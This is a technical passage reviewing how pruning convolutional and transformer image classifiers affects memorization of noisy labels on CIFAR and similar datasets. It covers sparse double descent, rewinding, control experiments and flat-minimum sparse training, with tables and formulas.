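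Accuracy also has less far to fall in a two-class task. With 45 percent of the labels wrong, the true class leads the other class by 10 points in a two-class task, but leads each of the others by 50 points in a ten-class task with symmetric noise. A ten-class network can therefore learn a great deal from very noisy labels before it starts to memorize them, and its accuracy can then drop much further. When 50 percent of the labels in a two-class task are wrong, they give the network nothing to learn.

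A full ten-class CIFAR-10 run at 50 percent symmetric noise would settle this if it used the large networks and long schedules that showed no decline on cats and dogs. A version that needs less compute would keep the two classes and put random labels on half of the cat and dog images themselves.

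## Pruning the network and reading accuracy against sparsity

Early stopping limits the time a full-size network has to memorize wrong labels. Pruning removes weights and lets training run to the end. On CIFAR with noisy labels, test accuracy often gets worse at first as pruning removes more weights. A smaller network should have less room to memorize wrong labels, so one might instead expect accuracy to improve steadily until the network is too small to learn the classes.

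### The pruning loop

The usual procedure is iterative magnitude pruning:

1. Train the dense network to the end of its schedule.
2. Rank the weights by absolute value, across all layers together, and set the smallest 20 percent permanently to zero.
3. Retrain the remaining weights on the same images with the same noisy labels.
4. Record training accuracy, best and last test accuracy, and the memorized fraction.
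5. Return to step 2, ranking only the weights that are left, until almost none remain.

Each round removes a fifth of what is left, so the share of weights remaining after $r$ rounds is $0.8^r$. For a ResNet-18 with 11.1 million weights, that gives:

| Rounds | Share left | Sparsity | Weights left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 11.1 million |
| 3 | 51.2% | 48.8% | 5.7 million |
| 10 | 10.7% | 89.3% | 1.2 million |
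| 20 | 1.2% | 98.8% | 128,000 |
| 30 | 0.12% | 99.88% | 13,700 |

Thirty rounds of pruning take 31 training runs, or almost 5,000 epochs at 160 epochs per run. The later runs are no faster, because the usual software still multiplies by the pruned weights, which are set to zero.

Gradient-based pruning removes the weights with the smallest $|w \cdot \partial L/\partial w|$, which estimates how much the loss $L$ would change if the weight $w$ were set to zero. This score depends on the labels, so wrong labels can affect it directly. Random pruning removes weights regardless of their size or gradient.

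There are four common ways to retrain:

- **Lottery ticket rewinding** resets the surviving weights and the learning rate to their values early in the first run. He and colleagues go back to batch 1,000, about two and a half epochs in.
- **Learning-rate rewinding** keeps the trained weights and repeats the learning-rate schedule.
- **Fine-tuning** keeps the trained weights and continues at a small, fixed learning rate.
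- **Scratch retraining** gives the surviving weights new random values.

The choice between fine-tuning and lottery ticket rewinding matters for a study of memorization. Fine-tuning starts from weights that have already fitted the wrong labels. Lottery ticket rewinding resets the remaining weights to their values before most memorization, so only the choice of which weights to keep still depends on what the network memorized.

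### Four phases of sparsity

He and colleagues pruned a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at nominal noise rates of 20, 40 and 80 percent, and plotted its last accuracy against sparsity. They call the resulting curve sparse double descent and divide it into four phases:

- **Light phase.** The network has weights to spare. Its training and test accuracy stay close to those of the dense network.
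- **Critical phase.** The network can only just fit all the training labels. Training accuracy is about to drop, and test accuracy falls and then begins to recover.
- **Sweet phase.** The network can no longer fit all the wrong labels, and test accuracy climbs, often above that of the dense network.
- **Collapsed phase.** Too few weights remain to learn the classes, so training and test accuracy both drop.

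This is the double descent curve for model size, read from right to left. With more noise, the critical phase moves to lower sparsity, because fitting more wrong labels takes more weights. The sweet phase generally moves to higher sparsity. A network that can't fit all the wrong labels may still fit some of them, so shrinking the network further helps when there are more wrong labels.

He and colleagues also found the pattern with asymmetric and pair-flip noise, in a VGG-16, and in a ResNet-101 on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. Networks at all sparsities had stopped changing by the end of training, so unfinished training does not explain the recovery in accuracy.

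Gradient-based and random pruning produced the same fall and recovery in accuracy on CIFAR-100 at 40 percent noise. The random pruning result rules out the idea that accuracy falls only because magnitude is a bad guide to which weights matter.

The pattern also appeared with all four retraining methods, but at different sparsities. With new random weights, the critical and sweet phases both came at lower sparsity. At some sparsities, the rewound network was still in its critical phase while the reinitialized one had reached its sweet phase and was more accurate. This seems to contradict Frankle and Carbin's lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large network contains small subnetworks that train well from their original starting weights and far worse from new ones. But when two accuracy curves have similar shapes and one is shifted along the sparsity axis, the more accurate network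 can differ from one sparsity to another, so a comparison at a single sparsity doesn't show which starting weights are better overall.

Quétu and Tartaglione (2023) saw a similar shift in *DSD²* on CIFAR-100 at 10 percent noise. The critical phase came later in pruning with rewinding than with new random weights, and later still when they kept the trained weights and repeated the schedule. New random weights gave worse results, and keeping the trained weights with a reduced learning rate also hurt accuracy. The delay may occur because a network with useful starting values can fit all the labels with fewer weights, so it has to lose more of them before it stops memorizing.

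### The curve at 10, 20 and 50 percent noise

He and colleagues show their curves as plots without a table of accuracies. Quétu and Tartaglione repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with nearly the same settings and printed the accuracy of the best ResNet-18 at each noise rate:

| Noise rate | Best accuracy over all sparsities | Sparsity | Weights left | Phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89.7% | 86.58% | 1.5 million | Light |
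| 12.5% | 87.6% | 86.58% | 1.5 million | Light |
| 15% | 87.0% | 99.81% | 21,000 | Sweet |
| 17.5% | 86.3% | 99.84% | 18,000 | Sweet |
| 20% | 85.7% | 99.81% | 21,000 | Sweet |
| 50% | 77.1% | 99.88% | 13,000 | Sweet |

When label noise rises from 12.5 to 15 percent, the most accurate network becomes 70 times smaller, but its accuracy drops by only 0.6 points. The accuracy curve has one peak in the light phase and another in the sweet phase, and the two are almost equally high near 15 percent noise. Someone testing only at 10 percent noise would therefore choose moderate pruning, while someone testing only at 20 percent would remove nearly all the weights. On CIFAR-100, the best network was still in the light phase at 20 percent noise but was in the sweet phase at 50 percent.

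A common way to save computation is to stop pruning when accuracy first drops. Quétu and Tartaglione measured how this affects accuracy in a VGG-like network with 4.9 million weights. The table gives accuracy, with sparsity in brackets.

| Data and noise rate | Best over all sparsities | Stopping at the drop |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 76.0% (99.5%) | 76.0% (99.8%) |
| CIFAR-10, 20% | 74.5% (99.6%) | 60.2% (36.0%) |
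| CIFAR-10, 50% | 64.4% (99.8%) | 38.6% (48.8%) |
| CIFAR-100, 10% | 48.1% (99.5%) | 44.9% (91.4%) |
| CIFAR-100, 20% | 52.1% (99.6%) | 30.3% (96.5%) |
| CIFAR-100, 50% | 30.2% (99.8%) | 14.7% (95.6%) |

On CIFAR-10 at 20 percent noise, the rule stopped after two rounds and gave up 14 points. At 10 percent, it didn't stop the search until the end and cost nothing. (The CIFAR-100 network did better at 20 percent noise than at 10, which more noise can't explain, so differences of a few points in this table deserve little weight.)

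They also propose a cheaper warning signal, based on how often each neuron is active. If a neuron is active for a share $p$ of the training images, its entropy is

$$H = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

The average entropy over all neurons, which can be measured without trusted labels, stayed roughly constant while the network could fit every label and fell once it no longer could. The experimenter can therefore ignore drops in accuracy until the entropy falls, and only then apply the usual stopping rule.

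Another remedy was distillation, which trains the VGG-like network partly on the predictions of a ResNet-18 teacher. This removed the dip at all three noise rates. At 20 percent noise on CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy from 74.5 to 81.5 percent with a dense teacher and to 86.9 percent with a pruned one. The improvement comes partly from the larger teacher, so experiments meant to measure the effect of pruning should not use distillation.

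### Sparsity depends on where the network started

At 99 percent sparsity, a ResNet-18 has 111,000 weights left, while a network that started with 100,000 has 1,000. Arora, Irto and colleagues (2023) show in *Quantifying lottery tickets under label noise* why the number of remaining weights is often more useful than sparsity. They trained ResNet-18s of many widths on CIFAR-10 with 20 percent label noise, added by permutation, and pruned each network until its accuracy collapsed.

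| Weights in the dense network | Dense accuracy | Weights in the best pruned network | Sparsity | Pruned accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128,271 | 85.7% | 17,211 | 86.6% | 85.9% |
| 238,155 | 84.1% | 16,359 | 93.1% | 85.7% |
| 1,689,080 | 81.3% | 19,647 | 98.8% | 87.0% |
| 3,798,420 | 83.5% | 35,028 | 99.1% | 87.2% |
| 10,546,700 | 85.4% | 49,799 | 99.5% | 87.2% |
| 23,725,050 | 86.3% | 57,356 | 99.8% | 87.1% |

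The dense networks differ in size by a factor of 185, but the best pruned networks differ by a factor of only 3.5. The best pruned networks are also closer in accuracy, all within 1.5 points of one another, compared with a 5-point spread for the dense networks. Pruning helps most when the dense network is near the interpolation threshold. The network with 1.7 million weights gains 5.7 points, while the smallest gains 0.2. The accuracy gained by pruning under label noise therefore depends on the dense network as much as on the pruning.

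The agreement is weaker on MNIST. The best pruned networks there had between about 4,900 and 17,100 weights, with test errors between 4.8 and 9.7 percent. The largest dense network, with 8.8 million weights, had an error of 9.1 percent, slightly lower than that of its best pruned version.

Arora and colleagues interpret the size of the best pruned network as the effective number of parameters that the task requires. This size grew with the number of CIFAR-10 classes, and on synthetic data it roughly doubled when separating the classes took two planes instead of one. It was similar across architectures on CIFAR-10, at about 44,600 weights for a DenseNet, 44,500 for a VGG and 39,500 for a ResNet. But it also depends on label noise. In Quétu and Tartaglione's runs on the same images, the best network had 1.5 million weights at 10 percent noise and 13,000 at 50 percent.

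The definition also picks the best pruned network by its test error, which flatters it slightly, just as picking the best epoch does.

### How a study can miss the dip

He and colleagues note that the critical phase often covers a narrow range of sparsities, and that the sweet phase usually lies beyond 90 percent under label noise. A study that measures accuracy at 0, 50, 80, 90 and 95 percent sparsity could miss both. At 95 percent, a ResNet-18 still has 555,000 weights, over ten times as many as remain in the best pruned versions of dense networks of similar size. Adding a point at 99 percent still leaves a large gap, because the standard loop visits ten sparsities between 90 and 99 percent. Removing a constant share of the remaining weights at each step shrinks the network by the same ratio each time, which suits this curve better than equal steps in sparsity.

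Without added noise, the dip is hard to see, and He et al. offer two possible explanations. The first is that the dip is too small to stand out from the ordinary fluctuations in pruning experiments, since Nakkiran et al. had found little more than a plateau around the interpolation threshold on clean CIFAR-10. The second is that pruning may also regularize the network in other ways, for instance by disturbing the weights, and this benefit could cancel a small loss. Neither explanation is evidence that the dip exists in clean data.

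The dense network must also be large enough to start above the threshold. Quétu and Tartaglione found that, at 50 percent noise, shallow or narrow VGG-like networks showed only the rise and final fall in accuracy, and the dip appeared as they added layers or filters. They saw no dip with a ResNet-18 or a ResNet-50 on ImageNet without added noise, and attribute this to both networks being too small for the data set. They did find the dip on CIFAR-100N, a version of CIFAR-100 with labelling errors made by people, so the effect doesn't depend on artificial noise.

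Removing whole convolutional filters gave a different curve, in which accuracy rose and then fell, with no dip at the start. With 50 percent label noise on CIFAR-10, a shallow network's accuracy was 66.8 percent with 512 filters, 68.4 percent with 128 and 65.2 percent with 32. Quétu and Tartaglione nevertheless describe this result as similar to their others.

### Vision transformers and weight decay

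A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and learns which to combine, without a convolutional network's built-in focus on neighbouring pixels. *Sparse Double Descent in Vision Transformers* (Quétu, Milovanović and Tartaglione, 2023) compares pruning in a vision transformer and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with 10, 20 or 50 percent of the labels replaced by wrong ones. Both networks showed sparse double descent at every noise rate.

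Strong weight decay removed the dip in the transformer. The dip was clear at the usual setting of 0.03. Raising the setting to 1 removed it at 10 and 20 percent noise and improved accuracy. At 50 percent noise, some of the dip remained until the setting reached 3. However, strong weight decay also made the network collapse at lower sparsity. It makes the weights more alike in size, so fewer of them are clearly dispensable.

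The same remedy failed for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 at 50 percent noise. When Quétu and Tartaglione raised weight decay tenfold, from 0.0001 to 0.001, the dip only moved to lower sparsity. Dropout and heavier augmentation didn't remove it either. Quétu and colleagues suggest that transformers tolerate the strong decay because they have less built-in structure. They may be right, but the two tests don't isolate the effect of architecture, because the transformer's weight decay rose by a factor of 33 to 100 and the networks used different optimizers.

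### Pruning and early stopping overlap

He and colleagues' curves show last accuracy. When they plotted best accuracy instead for the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 at 40 percent noise, most of the dip vanished. Best accuracy tended to rise from the light phase into the early sweet phase and then fall. It dropped only slightly in the critical phase.

So the networks in the critical phase had learned the classes about as well as the others at some point during training, but later lost that accuracy. This late decline accounts for most of the damage, and early stopping prevents it. Pruning into the sweet phase also prevents it, because it leaves too few weights to fit the wrong labels, and the experimenter doesn't have to find the right epoch.

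A rough comparison suggests that pruning and early stopping recover similar amounts of accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with 20 and 50 percent noise, the dense DivideMix baseline had best accuracies of 86.8 and 79.4 percent, while Quétu and Tartaglione's best pruned networks reached 85.7 and 77.1 percent. If the pruned networks' figures are end-of-run accuracies, pruning recovered most of what perfect early stopping would have. The small gaps mean little because the architectures and training lengths differ. However, at 50 percent noise, the pruned network's 19-point advantage over the dense network's last accuracy of 57.9 percent is much too large to attribute to these differences.

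The rise in best accuracy up to the early sweet phase suggests that combining pruning with early stopping can do slightly better than early stopping alone. But He and colleagues trained every network to the end before choosing which weights to remove, so memorized labels could influence the choice. A separate experiment could stop training early in every round, which would rank the weights before most memorization happens and might keep different ones.

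To separate the effect of pruning from that of early stopping, an experimenter needs to measure the accuracy of both the dense and the pruned network at least twice, at the end of training and at an epoch chosen by a fixed validation rule. If pruning helps only at the end of training, early stopping would have given the same benefit with one training run instead of thirty. The pruned network also trains for much longer than the dense one, and Jin and colleagues tested how much of its advantage comes from the extra training.

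### Wrong labels return with the weights

In *AC/DC*, Peste, Iofinova and colleagues (2021) tracked individual mislabelled images through training that alternated between sparse phases, which kept only the largest weights, and dense phases, in which all weights could train again. They randomly changed the labels of 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images, 2 percent of the set, and trained a ResNet20 at target sparsities from 50 to 95 percent.

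Without data augmentation, the dense network eventually fitted all 1,000 random labels. Before the first cut in the learning rate, it still assigned at least 70 percent of the images with these labels to their true class, but it memorized the wrong labels soon after. Networks with target sparsities of 50 and 75 percent memorized them in much the same way.

In sparse phases at 90 and 95 percent sparsity, the network assigned most of the mislabelled images to their true class, but in dense phases it returned to the wrong labels. Removing the small weights was enough to undo most of the memorization without erasing what the network had learned about the classes.

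With random crops and flips, even the dense network matched only a little over 60 percent of the random labels. At 90 and 95 percent sparsity, the networks memorized very few of these labels and assigned almost 90 percent of the mislabelled images to their true class. The dense network produced by this alternating training also memorized fewer wrong labels than an ordinary dense network.

A ResNet20 has only about 270,000 weights, so 90 and 95 percent sparsity leave 27,000 and 13,500. That is roughly the size of the best pruned networks in the other studies, even though the best ResNet-18 was 99.8 percent sparse. However, the noise rate here is far below 10 percent, and a network that doesn't fit 1,000 wrong labels may still fit 10,000.

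### When the wrong labels follow a pattern

Symmetric noise assigns wrong labels at random, so a network can only memorize them. Human mistakes are often more systematic, for example when annotators confuse small dogs with cats. Benjelloun, Lamiroy and Koudou (2022), in *Convolutional Network Fabric Pruning With Label Noise*, imitated such mistakes by training a separate network as an annotator, stopping its training when its test error reached 10 or 20 percent, and using its predictions as labels.

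The pruned network is a convolutional fabric, a grid of layers and image resolutions that contains many ordinary convolutional networks as paths. Pruning removed whole connections in the grid first and then single weights. This happened after 5 epochs, after 75 epochs, or in steps between the two. The table compares the dense fabric's accuracy on clean test labels with the average for six fabrics pruned by magnitude, three at 95 percent sparsity and three at 97 percent.

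| Data and noise rate | Dense | Pruned, average of six | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0% | 93.6% | 90.8% | −2.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 86.9% | 86.1% | −0.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 20% | 79.8% | 80.9% | +1.1 |
| CIFAR-100, 0% | 72.5% | 64.2% | −8.3 |
| CIFAR-100, 10% | 69.3% | 62.3% | −7.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 20% | 61.5% | 59.3% | −2.2 |

Pruning becomes less harmful as noise increases, and on CIFAR-10 with 20 percent noise, all six pruned fabrics beat the dense one. This agrees with Quétu and Tartaglione's finding that the best CIFAR-10 network becomes very sparse between 10 and 20 percent noise, and that on CIFAR-100 this happens at a higher noise rate. But each row has only one dense run, so a one-point difference could be partly luck.

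The table leaves out fabrics pruned by the gradient-based rule, which did better than magnitude pruning in all six comparisons on CIFAR-10 at 20 percent noise. Benjelloun and colleagues computed those gradients on the test set, so the test images influenced which weights were kept, making the comparison unfair to magnitude pruning.

They also checked how often the networks gave *test* images the annotator's wrong label. They expected smaller networks to make this error less often, but pruned fabrics generally made it more often. A network can't have memorized the label of an image it never trained on, so it must have learned the annotator's way of making mistakes. Pruning can remove memorized exceptions, but we have no reason to expect it to remove a mistake the network has learned as a general rule. Results from symmetric noise are therefore weak evidence about whether pruning helps with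 systematic labelling errors.

### Distance from the starting weights

Why does accuracy fall before it rises? He and colleagues propose that it depends on how far training moves the weights from their initial values. The theory of early stopping gives some reason to think so, because a network has to move its weights a long way to give nearly identical images different labels. They measure the distance from the initial dense network to the trained pruned one, counting removed weights as zero. Written out, its square is

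$$D^2 = \sum_{\text{kept}} (w - w_0)^2 + \sum_{\text{removed}} w_0^2$$

where $w_0$ is a weight's initial value and $w$ its final one.

In a small fully connected network on MNIST with 20 percent noise, the distance grew as test accuracy fell in the critical phase, peaked near the turning point and shrank as accuracy recovered. Around the threshold, a network apparently has to move its few remaining weights further to fit every wrong label.

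On CIFAR, the account fails to explain the drop in accuracy. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 at 20 percent noise, the distance did shrink during the recovery, but it was no larger in the critical phase than in the dense network, even though accuracy was lower. He et al. attribute this to the distance's dependence on how the weights are scaled. Multiplying all the weights in one layer by a constant and dividing those in the next layer by the same constant changes the distance without changing any prediction. Batch normalization, which rescales each layer's outputs, makes the problem worse.

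That is a good reason not to expect a clean match, but it also makes the match on MNIST less convincing, since networks there can rescale their layers too. Another problem arises at high sparsity. The second sum in the formula depends on the initial values of the removed weights, so retraining can't change it. When 99 percent of the weights are gone, this sum can dominate the distance, whether or not the remaining weights have memorized anything. The evidence is a correlation, and nobody in these experiments held the distance fixed to see whether the dip disappeared.

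### The evidence against flatness

A rival explanation is that pruning leads training to flat minima, where small changes to the weights barely raise the training loss. Researchers often associate flat minima with good accuracy on new data. He and colleagues considered it unfair to compare flatness between networks with different numbers of weights, so they tested this explanation indirectly. They restored the removed weights at zero and trained the full network for another 160 epochs at a learning rate of 0.001. If the pruned network had been in a broad, flat minimum, it should have stayed there with such small steps.

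After the pruned weights were restored, the network left the pruned solution and overfitted severely. The training loss fell steadily along a straight line from the pruned solution to the new one, so no loss barrier had kept the network at the pruned solution. Networks that had been sparser before the restoration tended to end up in sharper minima.

This shows that the high accuracy in the sweet phase lasts only as long as the weights stay removed, as the alternating phases of Peste and colleagues also suggest. It is weaker evidence about flatness, because a pruned network trains only its surviving weights, and its minimum could be flat in those directions even if the loss drops steeply once other weights can move.

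### Pruned networks are less sure of themselves

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 80 percent of the images it classifies with 80 percent confidence. Arora and colleagues measured calibration by the average gap between confidence and accuracy. On clean CIFAR-10 test labels, the best pruned network had a gap of 12.2 points, slightly worse than the dense network's 10.1. On MNIST, the gap was 11.4 points for the pruned network and 5.2 for the dense one. The dense networks were overconfident, while the pruned ones were underconfident.

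The best pruned networks were almost perfectly calibrated when the test labels had the same noise as the training labels. This is because, at a nominal 20 percent noise by permutation, 82 percent of cat photographs are labeled "cat". A network that has learned this without memorizing individual images should give even an unmistakable cat a probability of about 82 percent, which is right for noisy labels but too cautious for clean ones.

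An experimenter who knows the noise rate can correct for this. If $q$ is the predicted probability of a class under the noisy labels, the probability under clean labels is

$$p = \frac{q - \rho/K}{1-\rho}$$

for a permutation or a draw from all classes. With $\rho = 0.2$ and $K = 10$, a prediction of 82 percent becomes 100 percent. The same correction would not help a dense network that has memorized its training labels, because its confidence no longer reflects how often the labels are wrong.

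## Finding out why pruning helps or hurts

An iteratively pruned network is smaller than its dense original, but it has also trained for many more epochs and repeated the learning-rate schedule in every round. A rule determined which weights to keep, and those weights may have been reset to earlier values. Any of these differences could change the network's accuracy under label noise, so finding the cause requires control runs that change one of them at a time.

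Jin and colleagues ran the most complete set of these controls. They mainly used iterative magnitude pruning with learning-rate rewinding. Across 13 combinations of network, data set and nonzero label-noise rate, the pruned network was more accurate than the dense one in 11 and about as accurate in the other two.

The largest gains were for VGG-16, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. Jin and colleagues reported gains of 5.2, 16.1 and 34.6 points at 15, 30 and 60 percent noise, respectively. The table gives test accuracy for this network and for each control.

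| VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 | 0% noise | 15% | 30% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, one ordinary run | 93.4% | 82.5% | 68.5% | 37.3% |
| Dense, as much training as the pruned network | 94.0% | 84.0% | 71.8% | 40.5% |
| Dense but narrower, one ordinary run | 93.3% | 85.7% | 82.6% | 73.2% |
| Pruned by magnitude | 94.1% | 87.5% | 84.5% | 74.7% |
| Pruned at random | 93.6% | 85.4% | 82.2% | 72.7% |
| Pruned by magnitude, weights rewound | 93.8% | 88.0% | 85.2% | 76.2% |
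| Dense, trained without the images the pruned network gets wrong | – | 91.2% | 89.9% | 82.2% |

(The gain at 60 percent noise depends on which printed figure one uses. Jin and colleagues give the pruned network's test error as 25.3, 25.5 and 27.9 percent in different tables, so the gain is somewhere between 34.8 and 37.4 points.)

At 60 percent noise, the dense network's accuracy is almost exactly the 37.4 percent (93.4 × 0.4) that the earlier formula predicts for a network that has memorized all its training labels. Pruning therefore had a lot of lost accuracy to recover.

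### Longer training or fewer weights

Jin and colleagues isolated the effect of the extra training by training the dense network for as many steps as the pruned one, with the same repeated schedule, but without removing any weights. On clean labels this worked as well as pruning, and the same was true of ResNets on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Without added noise, the benefit of pruning these networks therefore seems to have come from the longer training, with no measurable benefit from removing weights.

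With noisy labels, longer training did worse than pruning in 9 of the 13 settings. Longer training improved VGG-16 by 1.5, 3.2 and 3.2 points at the three noise rates, while pruning improved it by 5.0, 16.0 and 37.4. For a ResNet-20 at 60 percent noise, longer training improved it by less than half a point and pruning by about 15.

The opposite control reduces the number of weights without pruning. Jin and colleagues trained a series of dense networks from scratch, each with 80 percent of the width of the one before. (The number of weights in a convolutional layer is proportional to the product of its input and output widths, so each step leaves about 64 percent of them.) Narrowing didn't help on clean labels, but on noisy labels the best narrower VGG-16 gained 3.2, 14.0 and 35.9 points over the full-width network. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, narrower networks were never more than about 2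 points behind pruned ones under noise. The narrower ResNet-20 matched its pruned counterpart at every noise rate. On MNIST with 10 and 15 percent noise, a narrower version of LeNet, a small network, beat the pruned version by 2.1 and 3.9 points.

For VGG-16, longer training and having fewer weights account for nearly all of the gain from pruning. At 15 percent noise, they add 4.7 points together, compared with 5.0 from pruning. At 60 percent noise, having fewer weights accounts for almost the whole gain. Someone who only wants a small network that resists random label noise may therefore do about as well with a narrower dense network, which needs one ordinary training run per width and, unlike a pruned network, runs faster on normal hardware.

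Jin and colleagues tested whether pruned and narrower networks fail to fit the same training images. They gave both kinds of network equal training, this time pruning in a single step. For each method, they listed the tenth of the training images whose loss had changed most. At 15 percent noise on VGG-16, the two lists shared about 73 percent of their images, against 10 percent by chance. At 60 percent noise, they shared only about 21 percent. The lower figure is hard to interpret because, with more than half the labels wrong, two networks could avoid fitting the wrong labels equally well and still produce different lists.

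### Which weights go, and where the rest restart

Removing weights at random worked better than removing the smallest ones (magnitude pruning) in 9 of the 13 noisy settings, the nine with LeNet, ResNet-20 and ResNet-32. Magnitude pruning worked better in all three VGG-16 settings and on ImageNet, but even there the choice of weights mattered little. Random removal still gained 35.4 points on VGG-16 at 60 percent noise.

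Random removal was slightly worse than magnitude pruning on clean labels for all five networks, so noise seems to change which rule is better. One possible reason is that magnitude pruning keeps the largest weights at the values they had after fitting the wrong labels, while random removal breaks up more of what the network memorized. Jin and colleagues didn't test this, and the VGG-16 results count against it, since that network had memorized the most.

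Rewinding the weights gives clearer evidence. When Jin and colleagues rewound the surviving weights as well as the learning rate, accuracy improved in 10 of 18 settings (clean ones included), fell in 2 and stayed about the same in 6. The largest improvement was on MNIST at 15 percent noise, from 90.0 to 95.6 percent. On clean CIFAR data, rewinding the weights lowered accuracy by a few tenths of a point. We would expect this pattern if resetting the weights erases memorized labels along with some useful training.

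### Loss on right and wrong labels

Accuracy alone doesn't show how the pruned network treats the wrong labels, so Jin and colleagues measured the training loss separately on correctly and incorrectly labelled images. The cross-entropy loss on an image is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network assigns to the image's label. A loss of 0.06 corresponds to a probability of 94 percent, and a loss of 3.28 to about 4 percent.

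It helps to know what the losses would be with no memorization at all. Imagine a network that always recognizes the true class, knows the noise rate, and has stored nothing about individual images. With wrong labels drawn evenly from the other $K-1$ classes at an effective rate $\eta$, its losses would be

$$\text{right labels: } -\ln(1-\eta), \qquad \text{wrong labels: } -\ln\frac{\eta}{K-1}$$

The last column below uses these formulas. The other two give Jin and colleagues' measurements for VGG-16.

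| Noise rate and labels | Dense | Pruned | No memorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15%, wrong labels | 0.06 | 3.28 | 4.09 |
| 15%, right labels | 0.03 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| 30%, wrong labels | 0.12 | 2.99 | 3.40 |
| 30%, right labels | 0.07 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| 60%, wrong labels | 0.27 | 2.55 | 2.71 |
| 60%, right labels | 0.14 | 1.17 | 0.92 |

The dense network fitted wrong labels almost as closely as right ones. After pruning, its losses were much closer to those of a network that had memorized nothing. The remaining differences could arise without memorization. If a network sometimes assigns less probability to the true class, it assigns more to the others, which raises its loss on right labels and lowers it on wrong ones.

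These losses also help explain why pruning does so little for some networks. At 15 percent noise, the dense ResNet-20 had a loss of 2.63 on the wrong labels, so it had fitted few of them, and pruning raised its accuracy by only about half a point. On CIFAR-100, at 15 and 30 percent noise, the dense ResNet-32 had a loss above 4 on the wrong labels, and pruning made no real difference. But the average loss can be high even when a network has memorized some of the wrong labels. At 60 percent noise, the dense ResNet-20 had a loss of 2.21 on the wrong labels, not far from the 2.71 expected with no memorization, yet pruning raised its accuracy from 59.7 to about 75 percent. The memorized fraction would have been a more direct measure of memorization.

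Jin and colleagues also sorted the training images by how much each one influences training. Their score is the distance between the label and the network's predicted probabilities early in training, averaged over several networks:

$$\text{score}(x, y) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \lVert p_n(x) - y \rVert$$

Here $p_n(x)$ is the list of class probabilities from network $n$, and $y$ is a list with a 1 for the labelled class and 0 elsewhere. A high score means that the image has a strong effect on the weights during training. Such an image may be unusual but correctly labelled, or it may be mislabelled. The network benefits from learning only the first kind.

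Pruning changed the loss most on these high-scoring images, and it had two effects, one that lowered the loss and one that raised it. In the first, which Jin and colleagues call better training, the pruned network had a lower loss than the dense one at the best sparsity on clean data, especially on the influential images. In the second, additional regularization, the network can no longer fit everything at higher sparsity, and its loss rises most on the influential images. When many training labels are wrong, the second effect usually dominates at the best sparsity.

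The second effect appears slightly even on clean CIFAR-10. Jin and colleagues replaced part of a random training subset with the 1 percent of images whose loss rose most under pruning. Dense networks trained on the altered subset had test errors up to about half a percentage point higher. Some of the substituted images were ambiguous, such as a front view of a truck that could equally be an automobile.

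When some labels are wrong, better training also makes the network fit those labels more closely. With more than a tenth of its weights left, the pruned ResNet-20 had a slightly lower loss on mislabelled images than the dense one. Light pruning can therefore increase memorization, since each round trains the network further while it still has enough weights to fit the noise. This may contribute to the fall in accuracy at moderate sparsity, but it can't be the whole cause, because Nakkiran and colleagues found a similar peak in test error among narrower dense networks, which had no extra rounds of training.

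### Taking out the images the pruned network gets wrong

If pruning helps by leaving certain images unfitted, removing those images from the training set should help a dense network too. To test this, Jin and colleagues trained dense networks only on images for which the pruned network predicted the given label, keeping the total number of training steps the same.

The dense networks then did better than the pruned ones. At 60 percent noise, a dense VGG-16 reached 82.2 percent accuracy, about 7.5 points above the pruned network that had selected its training images. On CIFAR-100 at the same noise rate, a dense ResNet-32 trained this way reached 52.6 percent, compared with 44.2 for the pruned network. So a heavily pruned network is good at detecting wrong labels, but its small size makes it learn the classes less well. An experimenter can use the pruned network to select the training images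 and then train the full-size network on them.

As a check, Jin and colleagues also used the unpruned networks to choose the images. This did not help VGG-16, because the unpruned network had fitted nearly every wrong label and so excluded almost none of them. With ResNet-20 at 60 percent noise, it raised accuracy from 59.7 to 67.2 percent without pruning.

These experiments don't include a dense network that stops training early. The dense VGG-16 would probably have scored far above 37.3 percent at its best epoch. The controls therefore don't show that pruning works better than stopping before memorization starts, though they do explain how pruning undoes memorization.

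### Sparse training that also looks for flat minima

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE*, view sparsity much less favourably, calling it "a poor remedy for label noise" when used alone. Their method combines sparse training with a search for flat minima.

The usual measure of flatness is the largest eigenvalue $\lambda_{\max}$ of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Near a minimum, moving the weights by a distance $r$ in the worst direction raises the loss by about $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_{\max} r^2$, so a small $\lambda_{\max}$ means a flat minimum. Intuitively, flatness should help with wrong labels because a network needs precisely set weights to call one cat a truck while still recognizing similar cats, and a small shift in those weights would disrupt this fit.

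SAFE looks for weights $w$, at most $d$ of them nonzero, that minimize the worst loss within a distance $r$:

$$\min_{\lVert w \rVert_0 \le d}\; \max_{\lVert \epsilon \rVert \le r} L(w + \epsilon)$$

Nobody can solve this exactly for a neural network, so each training step approximates it:

1. Compute the gradient and move the weights a distance $r$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest.
2. Compute the gradient again at that worse point, and use it to update the original weights.
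3. Pull the weights slightly towards a nearby sparse network. SAFE picks a new target of this kind every 32 steps.

At the end, it sets all but the $d$ largest weights to zero, without retraining. Lee and colleagues compare it with an older method, ADMM (named after its optimization technique), which pulls the weights towards a sparse network in much the same way but without the uphill step. They trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with 25, 50 and 75 percent of the labels corrupted.

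| Sparsity | 25% noise, ADMM | 25%, SAFE | 50%, ADMM | 50%, SAFE | 75%, ADMM | 75%, SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 77.0% | 90.6% | 59.2% | 86.5% | 32.6% | 67.0% |
| 80% | 76.2% | 91.3% | 62.7% | 86.6% | 32.9% | 66.5% |
| 90% | 79.4% | 90.7% | 66.6% | 86.5% | 36.8% | 64.7% |
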